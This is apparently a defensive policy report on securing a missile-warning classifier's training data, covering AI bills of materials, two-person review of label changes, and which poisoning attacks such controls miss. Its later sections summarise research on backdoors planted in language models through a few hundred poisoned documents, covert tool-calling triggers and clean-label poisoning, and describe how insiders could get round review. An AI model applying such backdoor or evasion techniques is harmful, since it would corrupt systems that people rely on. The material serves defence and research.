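The firm also objected that the Army had no good database of known weaknesses in models and data pipelines, and that there was no agreed definition of such a weakness. It considered practical tools for tracing data lineage automatically to be "still years away". Intel's Atlas framework has since demonstrated parts of this tracing in preliminary tests, though only for a few models. A programme with one classifier and four data sources can record most of the steps with ordinary scripts, so the objection about lineage tools is weaker for missile warning than for a model trained on the open web.

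### The G7's minimum elements

In June 2025, about 14 months after the Army gave up the idea, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group set out the concept of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It published the detailed list, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Agencies from all seven countries issued the list in collaboration with the European Commission. The French agency, ANSSI, describes it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI, and expects it to change as the technology does.

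The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group grouped 50 elements of a bill of materials into seven clusters. The metadata cluster describes the bill of materials itself, including its author, version, date and signature. The other clusters cover the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security measures, and its performance indicators. The elements supplement an ordinary SBOM, so a supplier should provide both.

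The dataset cluster has ten fields. The table lists each field with the agencies' meaning and an entry for the training set in the missile-warning example. The version numbers and hashes are invented.

| Field | What belongs in it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name its creator gave it | Missile Warning Training Set |
| Description | Its use in training or testing, and whether it is public | Trains the launch classifier; private |
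| Content | Its subject and format | Labelled infrared tracks and cropped frames |
| Identifier | A unique reference | MWTS-3.1 |
| Hash | A hash of the dataset | SHA-384 Merkle root, 8e20… |
| Provenance | Origins, creator, collection, processing and labelling; how any synthetic data was made | Own archive 31,500 records; ally 8,500; supplier 10,000; simulator 150,000; lineage record 4b6d… |
| Statistical properties | Measures such as mean and variance, where relevant | 2,000 real launches; 48,000 other real events; 150,000 simulated records |
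| Sensitivity | Personal, copyrighted, national-security or other sensitive data | Classified |
| Dependency relationship | Software used to make it, and any dataset it largely derives from | Derived from MWTS-3.0; simulator 5.2; labelling tool 2.8 |
| Licence | A link to the terms of use | Government-owned, except the ally's and supplier's records |

The working group gave models, but not datasets, separate fields for a version and a hash algorithm. The example therefore puts the version in the identifier and names the algorithm beside the hash. The group's own example hashes the dataset file, which could leave out labels stored in a separate table. The Merkle root is better because its manifest covers every label and training weight.

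The list states that its elements are "not mandatory" and create no requirements or standards. It also states that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and has to be used with other security tools, such as software that scans for known vulnerabilities.

Friedman and Leiserson, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, doubt that an optional list can serve as a minimum. They find some elements, such as the one for security controls, too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently, and criticise the agencies for not consulting more widely when drawing up the list.

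Their own proposal separates dataset fields that companies could supply now from those that need more work. The first group includes the name, version or date, a hash or similar integrity check, supplier, creator, sensitivity and licence. The second group is the original sources, parent datasets, country of origin and processing history, which an investigator looking for poisoned data would want most. The missile-warning programme could fill in those fields for its own archive from the date its lineage records begin, but for the commercial supplier's 10,000 records it would have to rely on whatever the supplier kept.

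### What the July 2026 software elements add

On 29 July 2026, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies updated the general requirements for software bills of materials (SBOMs). CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash for each component, the hash algorithm's name, and the digital signature of the list's author. On a national security system, the author would presumably have to sign the list with ML-DSA-87, as they would a dataset.

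These rules do little for training data, though. The agencies define the component hash as a hash of an executable file, which a dataset is not. They also allow authors to leave out files that contain no code. A contractor could therefore satisfy every software element without mentioning the 150,000 simulated records. The agencies added no elements specific to AI and refer readers to the G7 list for more. Like the G7 list, their document creates no new requirements.

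Their rule on missing information is more useful. An author who leaves out required information has to state whether it is unknown or withheld. If the commercial supplier doesn't know which satellite recorded an event, the programme can look for other evidence. If the supplier knows but won't say, the programme can negotiate access or reject the data. The agencies also want a new bill of materials for every release, so each retraining of the classifier would need one.

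### A longer military proposal and two file formats

Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, proposes a standard AI-BOM for the whole department. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant writing in his own name, notes that Congress's explanatory statement on the 2026 defence act favours extending SBOM policies to AI where feasible. His version has seven parts:

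1. A model card, covering the model's architecture, origin, performance and known biases.
2. A data card, covering the origin, coverage, labelling method and known gaps of the training and test data.
3. The training history, including settings, infrastructure and intermediate checkpoints.
4. A list of all pre-trained models and parameters from elsewhere, with their origins and licences.
5. A list of software libraries and frameworks.
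6. The results of security tests in which a team attacks the model.
7. The government's rights to each component.

Courtney wants this package to accompany every model that one service transfers to another, so that the recipient can assess the model quickly. This would require more than the proposal the Army abandoned, and companies would probably object again. The test results are also a problem, because an enemy who obtained the package would learn which attacks had worked. A programme could store the results separately and include only their hash.

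Data cards, which a Pentagon testing manual already describes, have no binding format, so two services can document their data properly and still be unable to combine it. For example, one service might label sun glint as "not a launch" while another labels it "unresolved". Both cards would be accurate, but someone would have to relabel the records before training a model on both datasets.

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two file formats that CISA and its partners identify as widely used, could make the entries machine-readable. SPDX 3 has a dataset profile with fields for a dataset's type, size, intended use, availability, collection process, preprocessing, noise, known biases and update mechanism. It also has fields for confidentiality, personal information, anonymisation and the sensor that collected the data, the last of which suits satellite records. The confidentiality field uses the colours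 of the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme for sharing cybersecurity information, so a military programme would have to record classification levels elsewhere. SPDX can also record directly that a model was "trained on" or "tested on" a dataset.

CycloneDX lists a training dataset as a component of type "data", according to *Minimum Elements*, a developer's notes for sbomqs, a tool that scores SBOMs. The component's fields include contents, classification, sensitive data and governance, which covers the data's owners, stewards and custodians. Neither format seems to have a separate field for the people who labelled the data. The programme would have to record them in a general description, an extension or the linked lineage record.

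### Finding every model that used a bad dataset

Suppose that in March 2027 the allied country discovers that an intruder changed labels in its archive before it delivered the 8,500 records. It sends the service the hash of that delivery. The service searches the dataset entries for the hash and finds that versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the training set include the delivery. It then searches the model entries and finds that developers trained classifier 11 on version 3.0 and classifier 12 on version 3.1.

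The service then looks for anything that depends on either classifier. It finds that classifier 12 proposed the labels for a space-surveillance dataset, and that another office trained a model on that dataset. That office never received the ally's data and has no other reason to suspect its model. The search finds the model only because the dataset's entry lists classifier 12 as a labelling tool, a kind of software the G7's dependency field covers.

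These results are candidates for investigation. If the ally can identify the altered records, engineers can check whether each version's manifest includes them. If version 3.0 left out all short-range launches and the intruder changed only those, classifier 11 would not have learned from the false labels, and operators could go back to it while developers retrain classifier 12.

The search can miss a model if people recorded the same data differently. Converting the ally's files to another format changes their hashes, so the entry for each converted version has to identify the original delivery. Dataset names are less reliable than hashes because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, the same dataset can have several names and abbreviations. The programme should therefore enter the hash of every delivery on arrival, before anyone converts the files.

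### What the list can leave out

Every entry is a claim by whoever wrote the list. The commercial supplier could state that all 10,000 records came from its own satellites when it had bought 2,000 of them from another firm, and its signature on the list would still be valid. The minimum elements set out by CISA and its partners do not include checks of accuracy or completeness. CISA and its partners note that, for ordinary software, analysis tools can detect components missing from a list. It is hard to tell from a model's parameters which datasets produced them, so a buyer who wants more than the supplier's word needs signed training records, attested hardware or a repeat of the training run.

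A complete and accurate list also cannot reveal a fault that nobody has discovered. Researchers publish software flaws in shared databases, and a company can automatically check its SBOMs against them. Datasets have no equally established system, and one may never develop for military data, because victims would probably classify what they found. In the example, the service learns of the problem only because the ally decides to tell it.

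Classification also limits the list itself. A name such as "Launches of missile X seen by satellite Y" reveals what the satellite can detect. Statistics can be equally revealing. If an enemy learned that the training set held only 40 real launches of its new missile, it would know that a few false labels on them could do a lot of damage. The table entry would therefore have to stay on the classified network.

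The programme could keep a second version of the bill of materials on lower-classification networks, with a meaningless identifier in place of the dataset's name and most fields marked as withheld. An office there could ask a cleared custodian whether a model had used a certain delivery, and the custodian would answer yes or no. Even a yes or no reveals some information, so the custodian should log every question and limit who may ask.

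### How much suppliers should disclose

Companies' fears about intellectual property have swayed governments before. The Commerce Department made a similar retreat in its rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, according to Morgan Lewis. The department had proposed that importers and manufacturers file a bill of materials every year. After comments about how sensitive the information was, it instead required them to certify that they had examined their supply chains and to keep supporting documents, which it could request later.

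Friedman and Leiserson note that many developers of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so information relevant to security is often missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields for this information and have suppliers mark them as unknown, hoping that visible gaps will pressure suppliers to disclose more. They also suggest that buyers could start by requiring suppliers to track their components internally and answer specific questions about them. Congress already requires government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

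This protects trade secrets better than handing over the list, but the buyer has to trust that the supplier's records exist and are complete. Contract law and penalties for false claims give a supplier some reason to be truthful, but they help less if the supplier has itself been deceived. The supplier may also take days to answer, which is a long time if operators are relying on the affected model for missile warning.

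As a partial compromise, a developer could give the buyer a hash of each dataset without its name or description. The buyer could compare those hashes with the hash of a dataset known to be bad. Someone with a copy of a public dataset could still work out that the developer used it, though a private one would stay hidden. But this method would miss a bad dataset if the developer had removed even one record from it.

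The commercial objection has limited force in the missile-warning example. The service owns 31,500 of the 50,000 real records and pays the contractor that produces the simulated ones. It can list both sets without exposing anyone's trade secrets if the simulator contract gives it the necessary rights. Only the commercial supplier has much to protect. The programme could ask it for a signed hash of each delivery, the identity of the satellite that recorded each event, and notice within a fixed number of hours of discovering tampering. The supplier could keep the rest of its records under seal for an inspector to open after an incident.

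Security is a better reason for withholding the list, because an enemy who stole it would learn which sources to attack and where the training data is sparse. That risk justifies restricting who sees the list, but the programme still needs to make one. Without it, the service would have to ask every office what data its models were trained on while operators waited to learn whether they could trust those models.

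## Requiring two people for every label change

A two-person rule requires a second qualified person to agree to each label change before it enters the training set, so a bribed, coerced or careless analyst cannot make the change alone. A bill of materials helps later, after someone has noticed a false label, by letting an office find the models trained on it.

### Where the rule comes from

The US Air Force's version for nuclear weapons is called the Two-Person Concept. According to the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), it was meant to prevent anyone acting alone from making a mistake or following an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Units marked "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task. Each had to hold a reliability certification and know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other did something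 wrong. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team.

The Air Force counted it as a violation if a lone person in such a zone had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happened. By that standard, a label database that lets one person change a launch record is already in violation, even if its logs show no tampering. Equipment can also enforce the rule. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a short web article, describes missile silos where the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

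The armed forces also protect cryptographic keys this way. A US Air Force instruction on communications security applies "two-person integrity" to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, explains that two authorised people stay present whenever anyone handles the keys, and that the safe has two combination locks and nobody may hold both combinations.

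The equivalent for computer systems is dual authorization, control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalogue of safeguards. Two authorised people must approve an action before the system carries it out, and each organisation chooses which actions to cover. Another control, AC-5, calls for separation of duties, which means giving different parts of a job to different people. A programme meets that description if annotators set the labels and a custodian signs the finished dataset, but an annotator can still flip a label alone and the custodian will sign the dataset with the flipped label in it. Dual authorization for label changes would require a second person to approve the flip.

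NIST's control on system changes has the wording closest to a two-person rule for labels. According to *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a web copy of that control, two qualified people should approve and implement selected changes, and both should have the expertise to judge whether a change is correct.

No official document appears to apply any of this to training labels. Under the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, organisations should protect data against insiders from the moment they ingest it and consult NIST's catalogue for general security practice. In a draft set of controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed restrictions on access and changes but listed neither dual authorization nor separation of duties. NIST described the list as incomplete and assumed that users had already applied its moderate baseline. That baseline includes separation of duties, according to STIG Viewer's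 *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. NIST planned a fuller draft by mid-2026, but in late October the January outline was still the latest version on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

Trade advice from NHIMG, which publishes a journal on non-human and AI identities, comes closer to this requirement by recommending approval gates for high-impact label changes. These gates amount to a two-person rule if requesters cannot approve their own changes. Requiring two people for every label change therefore extends a general principle, and it fits the cyber agencies' aim of stopping any single party from manipulating data undetected.

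### A label change, step by step

The second analyst corrected the sun-glint label alone, using a radar track. Under a two-person rule, her correction would take five steps.

1. She files a change request with the record's hash, the old and new labels, her reason, and the hash of the radar track.
2. Software picks a reviewer at random from the analysts qualified on that type of event. Neither she nor her supervisor can choose.
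3. The reviewer opens the original sensor frames and the radar track, rather than her summary of them, and decides what the event was.
4. If he agrees, both of them sign the request. Because the request contains the record's hash, nobody can attach their signatures to a different record.
5. The ledger stores the signed request, and the database accepts the new label.

Before each run, the training software looks up every label in the ledger and blocks the run if a changed label lacks valid signatures from two different people. The check has to compare people rather than accounts, since one person may have two accounts.

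If the reviewer disagrees, a third analyst decides, and the ledger keeps the refused request. Otherwise a dishonest analyst could withdraw the request and refile it until a lenient reviewer approved it. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of refusing a false change, the analyst would have a 97% chance of getting it approved within five attempts.

The programme also needs to define "change" broadly enough to include deleting a record, moving it to the test set or altering its training weight. First labels are a harder problem, because an analyst who falsely labels a new launch on the day it arrives has not changed an existing label. The rule therefore has to cover first labels too, at least on the most important records.

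### Approving a label or labelling again

The reviewer can work in two ways. In an approval, he sees the proposed label and accepts or rejects it. In blind relabelling, he labels the record from the raw data without seeing the old or proposed label, and software compares his answer with the request.

Approving a proposed label is faster than relabelling the record blind, but it makes the reviewer more likely to agree with the request. Sun glint and a short missile burn seen through cloud can look alike, and a reviewer who reads "launch" on the request will tend to look for signs of a launch. Blind relabelling removes that cue, and it works better still if the software mixes requests with ordinary records so that the reviewer does not know which ones someone wants to change. The requester's evidence can still bias the reviewer, for example if she picked a radar track because it supports her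 case, so he should be able to search the archive for other evidence.

Blind relabelling also lets the programme measure how consistently its analysts label. The simplest measure is the share of records on which two analysts agree, but that share is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two analysts separately label the same 200 events.

| | B: launch | B: not a launch | Total |
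|---|---|---|---|
| A: launch | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: not a launch | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 184 of the 200 events, or 92%. But each calls only 10% of events launches, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

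κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value of 0.56 describes these two analysts' agreement better than 92% does, because they agreed on only 12 of the 28 events that at least one of them called a launch.

Kappa is a poor way to detect poisoning, however. Suppose an insider has flipped the labels on all 40 launches of the new missile, and a second team blindly relabels all 50,000 real records without a mistake. The two sets of labels differ on only 40 records, so kappa is still about 0.99. The programme would have to break the disagreements down by missile type to see that the labels differ on every launch of the new missile. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are true, because two analysts who learned from the same faulty instructions can agree perfectly and both be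 wrong.

### Fifty reviews or one

How changes reach the reviewer matters as much as who the reviewer is. Suppose an insider wants to make 50 false changes, and a reviewer has only a 10% chance of catching any one of them. If reviewers examine the changes singly and their chances of catching each one are independent, the probability that all 50 pass is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

If the insider instead submits the 50 changes as one batch, and the reviewer glances at the summary and has a single 10% chance of noticing something, the batch passes with probability 0.9. Every label has valid signatures from two people in both cases, but the insider is about 175 times more likely to succeed with the batch.

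Even careless reviewers are therefore useful if they look at each record. But an insider submitting false changes one at a time would on average get nine approved before the first was caught. When a reviewer catches a false change, the programme has to recheck the requester's earlier changes. It also has to recognise that the change was deliberate, which is hard because analysts often disagree in good faith and a single refusal looks like an honest mistake. Someone outside the team should therefore watch for requesters whose refused changes all alter labels in the same direction, for instance from "launch" to "not a launch".

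The figure of 0.5% depends heavily on the reviews being independent, and reviewers in one organisation seldom are. Most of them took the same course and use the same instructions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their training left them all unable to recognise the new missile, and that otherwise each review has a 20% chance of catching a false change. The average chance per review is still 10%, but the chance that all 50 changes pass rises from 0.5% to about 50%, because extra reviews don't help if none of the reviewers can recognise the missile. A reviewer with different training, perhaps from the allied country's service, would help more than a third colleague from the same office.

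Deference has a similar effect. A junior analyst may hesitate to refuse a senior officer's request, and a contractor's employee may not want to contradict the customer. Software can reduce this pressure by hiding the requester's name and rank until the reviewer has decided, though people in a small office may still recognise each other's work.

Tired reviewers are less likely to catch a bad change. If the chance of catching each one fell from 10% to 2% late in a shift, all 50 changes would pass 36% of the time. Reviewers are also more likely to miss bad changes because nearly every request they see will be honest. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers were not trained analysts, and checking a label is a different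 task from searching an image, so the figures only suggest the direction of the effect.

Computer suggestions can also make reviewers less vigilant, an effect psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded only 59% of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. If an older model proposes labels for missile-warning records, the interface should show its suggestion only after the reviewer has decided.

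### How honest staff get round the rule

Many label changes are made without a form that a second person could sign. An engineer who merges an ally's archive into the programme's own has to translate the ally's categories, usually with a short table. One line might change every "brief unresolved event" to "not a launch". Two people could approve that line without realising that it relabels 300 records, some of them launches of small missiles. The software should treat the table as a request to change every record it affects, show the reviewer how many there are, and send any record that enters or leaves the "launch" category for individual review.

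Changes to labelling code also need two people, because they can change labels that nobody has edited directly. For example, a script may label an event "launch" when the burn lasts longer than 40 seconds. If an engineer raises the threshold to 60, some events lose that label. A second engineer may confirm that the code does what its author intended, but an analyst is needed to judge the effect on the labels. The analyst needs a list of the records whose labels differ between the two versions.

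If a model proposes a label and one analyst clicks "confirm", only one person has judged the record, so the model's output should not count as a signature under the rule. The output still has to be traceable. In its draft for predictive AI, NIST suggests that organisations give each training pipeline its own identity and restrict automated accounts to specific datasets. If the ledger recorded that identity, the programme could later find every label that a faulty model proposed.

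A database administrator can usually bypass the form by editing the table of labels directly, and often does so for routine work such as repairing a failed import. NIST lists database administration among the privileged roles that organisations should monitor. The check before each training run would catch the edit, since the ledger would hold no matching request. But an administrator who also controls that check could switch it off, and one who manages accounts could create a fictitious second analyst and approve his own changes. The list of public keys that the software accepts is just as sensitive, because adding a key has the same effect as adding an analyst.

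NIST advises that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit function. For missile warning, this means at least three sets of administrators, one each for the label database, the accounts and keys, and the ledger. Adding an account or key should take two people, and so should deleting log entries. NIST covers deletion in a separate control on audit records, and Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces an older wording of that control. The Air Force also separated duties for the seals on nuclear components. The people who stored and accounted for the seals could not install them.

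### When both people are dishonest

Two conspirators can defeat a two-person rule if one requests the changes and the other approves them. NIST advises organisations to rotate dual-authorization duties to make such collusion harder. Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder still, because the requester cannot predict who will review the next change.

Having the software pick reviewers at random helps more when more colleagues are qualified. Suppose an insider with one accomplice wants to flip the labels on the 40 launches, and honest reviewers catch 10% of false changes. If the software picks a reviewer for each change from 19 colleagues, including the accomplice, all 40 changes pass about 1.9% of the time, compared with 1.5% without an accomplice. If only two colleagues are qualified on that missile and one is the accomplice, the figure rises to 13%. Few analysts may know a new missile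 well, so the records that most need protection probably have the fewest qualified reviewers. The programme could borrow reviewers from another unit or the allied service.

Conspirators also tend to know each other already. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for some 17 years until his arrest in 1985, and he recruited a Navy friend, his brother and his son. The software should not pair reviewers who are known to be relatives or close colleagues. It also should not pair two reviewers from the same contractor, because a manager who wants a batch finished on time can pressure both, even when no foreign power is involved.

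The nuclear surety rules set by DoD (2024) also bar people with access to a category of secret information about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards from joining a two-person team that may have access to a weapon. In a missile-warning programme, the equivalent is knowing which few false labels would do the most damage. The engineers who test the classifier for such weaknesses should therefore not approve label changes.

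An intruder who steals two analysts' credentials can pass the two-person check without an accomplice. Hardware security modules that require each owner's approval in person make this much harder. Honest reviewers can also approve harmful data, because in clean-label poisoning the label looks correct to anyone who checks it.

### Where the rule is worth its cost

The amount of extra work depends mostly on whether the rule covers only label changes or all labels. If analysts correct 300 labels a year and each review takes 15 minutes, a second reviewer spends 75 hours a year, or about two working weeks. That is little enough time to review every manual change. Reviewing first labels as well would take far longer, given the six years of work already estimated for all 50,000 real records.

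The programme has to choose which first labels a second analyst will review. Reviewing the 2,000 records labelled as real launches would take 500 hours, or about three months, but would miss any launch mislabelled "not a launch", such as the missile mistaken for sun glint. The programme could catch some of these by also reviewing records where other evidence conflicts with the label, such as a radar track at the same place and time, and a random sample of the rest. The 150,000 simulated records do not need individual review because their labels come from the simulator's settings. Two people who know the missiles should approve the settings file instead.

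A two-person rule can also make a dataset worse. An analyst who notices a wrong label may not bother to request a change if it means a form, a wait and possibly an argument. If the rule discourages enough honest corrections, the training set keeps more errors than the rule prevents. Whether this happens is uncertain, because there is no public record of how often insiders falsify military labels. The second reviewer also catches honest mistakes, which may be the main benefit in an ordinary year. Analysts would be less discouraged if the form were short and anyone could flag a record as doubtful without a second signature. The flag should not remove the record from training, or an insider could use it to take out all 40 launches.

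Waiting for a second person rarely matters in peacetime, because analysts can review requests while engineers prepare the next version of the dataset. In war, if an enemy fires a new type of missile, commanders may want the classifier retrained that night, when only one qualified analyst is on duty. NIST warns organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response. It also describes an "audited override", which lets designated people bypass a control in an emergency while the system logs it. The Air Force allowed departures from its two-person rule for nuclear weapons in an emergency that immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security, but did not count war-plan exercises as emergencies.

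The missile-warning programme could adopt a similar exception. One analyst would label the new records, the software would mark them as provisional, and the model's bill of materials would record that the model was trained on them. A second analyst would review the records within a fixed time, perhaps three days. If she rejected any, the engineers would retrain the model. In the meantime, operators would know which missile type to judge for themselves.

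## Which attacks the controls detect and which they miss

Suppose all four of the missile-warning programme's controls work as designed and nobody has stolen a key. Every record has a hash and a signature, the ledger holds an attestation for every step, each model has a bill of materials, and two qualified people sign every label change. An enemy can still poison the classifier, because most of these controls check only that the data matches an earlier copy, not that it matches what happened in the sky.

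In the table, "alarm" means a control stops the attack or alerts someone before the model goes into use. "Afterwards" means it helps investigators only once they have another reason for suspicion, and "silent" means it does neither. The table omits bills of materials, which never raise an alarm but can help the service find the affected models afterwards in all ten cases.

| Attack | Hashing and signing | Lineage records | Two-person rule |
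|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration in storage or transit | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm for labels, silent for sensor data |
| Substitution at download | Alarm, if the source published hashes before the swap | Afterwards | Silent |
| One insider changing labels | Afterwards | Afterwards | Alarm |
| Trusted supplier delivering poisoned records | Afterwards | Afterwards | Alarm if a reviewer sees a false label, otherwise silent |
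| Clean-label poisoning before the first signature | Afterwards | Afterwards | Silent |
| Adversary staging what the sensors see | Silent | Afterwards | Silent |
| Wrong simulator | Afterwards | Afterwards | Alarm if a reviewer sees the wrong setting, otherwise silent |
| Poisoned pre-trained model | Afterwards | Afterwards | Silent |
| Training code altered after approval | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
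| Model parameters (weights) altered after training | Alarm | Afterwards | Silent |

### What a passed check compares

A hash check depends on a trusted moment, which is the time when someone first signs an item and others start to rely on that version. If D(t₀) is the item at that moment and D(t) is the item that the training job reads later, the check tests whether

D(t) = D(t₀).

The controls detect unauthorised changes made after the trusted moment, t₀. They miss falsehoods already present in the data at that moment, D(t₀), because they do not test whether those data were true.

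Each item has its own trusted moment. It may be arrival at the ground station for a satellite track, delivery for the ally's records, approval of the settings file for the simulator, and the end of training for the model. The programme can move some of these moments earlier. If the ally signed each track on the day of recording, the check would expose an intruder's edits to the ally's archive between recording and delivery. But no one can sign a reading before the sensor takes it, so an adversary who controls the scene always acts before the trusted moment.

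The two-person rule is a partial exception because a reviewer checks the content of a record and can reject a label that was false from the start. But she can judge only from what she can see, and she needs some evidence that is independent of the attacker.

### Changes after signing, and the lone insider

If an intruder flips the labels on the 40 launches of the new missile after the custodian has signed the dataset, the root hash changes and the training run does not start. The same happens if he alters an infrared frame too slightly for an analyst to notice. An attacker therefore has to act before the custodian signs or have the authority to sign the dataset again.

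Hash checks also detect substitution at download, provided the source published its hashes before the swap. If someone replaces a file on the commercial supplier's server before the supplier computes its hashes, those hashes will match the replacement. The lineage record would still give the server and the date, which is useful once someone suspects that server.

An insider with a valid key can sign a false label. The new manifest matches that label, so the hash check passes, and only the two-person rule can stop him before training. Access to labels alone may be enough to plant a backdoor. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker changes only the labels, not the training images. A programme with strict controls on its sensor files but weak controls on its label table would be open to such attacks.

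### How few poisoned records an attacker needs

If an employee of the commercial supplier poisons some of its 10,000 records before the supplier signs them, the signature will still be valid and the hashes will still match on arrival. The programme's own analysts may notice false labels if they label the records again. Otherwise the controls help only after someone has found the poisoning, when the signature shows that the supplier delivered exactly those records.

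The employee's task is easier if a few poisoned records are enough. The best-known evidence on this is a study of language models by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, trying to make the model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase.

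The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

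Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. They note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, although there is less research on how practical this is.

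We can infer little about a missile-warning classifier from the figure of 250. The researchers tested a narrow set of behaviours in models that generate text, and they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further safety training that commercial models normally receive. A classifier of infrared events is far smaller, learns from a different kind of data, and typically goes through its training set many times. The proportions also differ, since 250 records would be 0.125% of the invented dataset and, if all of them were real launches, an eighth of the real launches in it.

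The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies even among language models. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the attacker's goal was to make the model call software tools covertly. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it shows that 250 is not a universal threshold.

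These results cast doubt on the joint guidance published by ASD's ACSC, which suggests adding clean data, including augmented copies, to "outnumber" the poisoned records when there are few of them. This makes sense for flipped labels, since 400 correctly labelled tracks of the new missile would contradict the 40 false ones. It probably works less well for backdoors, because clean records do not contain the trigger and so do not contradict what the model has learned about it. *SilentCall* even found that clean examples kept the backdoor hidden, since they taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. However, further training on clean data alone did slowly weaken one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

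### When every label is correct

Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled examples, so a reviewer has no false label to find. Researchers first showed such attacks on image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) assumed an attacker who knew the model and its parameters but not the training data. The attack succeeded every time when the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing model to tell dogs from fish. When the developer retrained all the layers, the attacker needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded in at most 60% of cases.

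*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes a later attack that requires less knowledge, using poisoned images that work on models the attacker has never seen. The images do harm even when an expert labels them correctly. The model misclassifies only the pictures the attacker chose, so measuring overall accuracy does not reveal the attack.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger requires neither a substitute model nor any of the victim's data. After 20 of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, were poisoned, the trained model put 95.72% of images with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. On a larger set of photographs with 100 classes, poisoning 0.4% of the data gave a success rate above 83% with no loss of accuracy on images without the trigger. The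 attacker's task has clearly become easier since 2018, although the figures are not directly comparable because the aim then was to misclassify one particular picture.

*HalluProbe* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as stealthier than those with false labels but generally weaker. Nearly all the evidence on clean-label attacks comes from ordinary photographs, and an infrared sensor with a changing background might blur a faint trigger.

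Human review does little against these attacks. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts them to a workflow in which a model chooses which records people label. The annotators label those records correctly, but the model can still learn the hidden pattern. ASD's ACSC concedes, in its guidance's discussion of web data, that subtle edits are harder to defend against when they look valid to human reviewers.

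Random inspection is as weak here as it is for simulated records. If the supplier's employee had poisoned 20 of the 10,000 records, an analyst who inspected 100 at random would have about an 18% chance of drawing at least one, and would still have to notice something odd about a record that looks normal. Software can search for statistical oddities instead. In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), five screening methods found at least 86% of records poisoned with a simple backdoor, but less than 23% of those poisoned by one clean-label attack.

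### Staged events and wrong simulations

An adversary can disguise a missile test so that the analyst on duty mistakes it for something else. The archive then receives a false label, which outside evidence might expose. The adversary can also produce real fires and explosions whose heat resembles that of a missile it plans to use. Analysts correctly label these events "not a launch", and the model may learn to dismiss the missile as well.

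In the second case, the adversary has chosen which true examples the model sees, so no record is false. The ground station signs what the satellite recorded, both reviewers agree on the label, and further evidence would only confirm it. Lineage records would help afterwards because they give the time and place of each event, so investigators could pull out everything from one test range.

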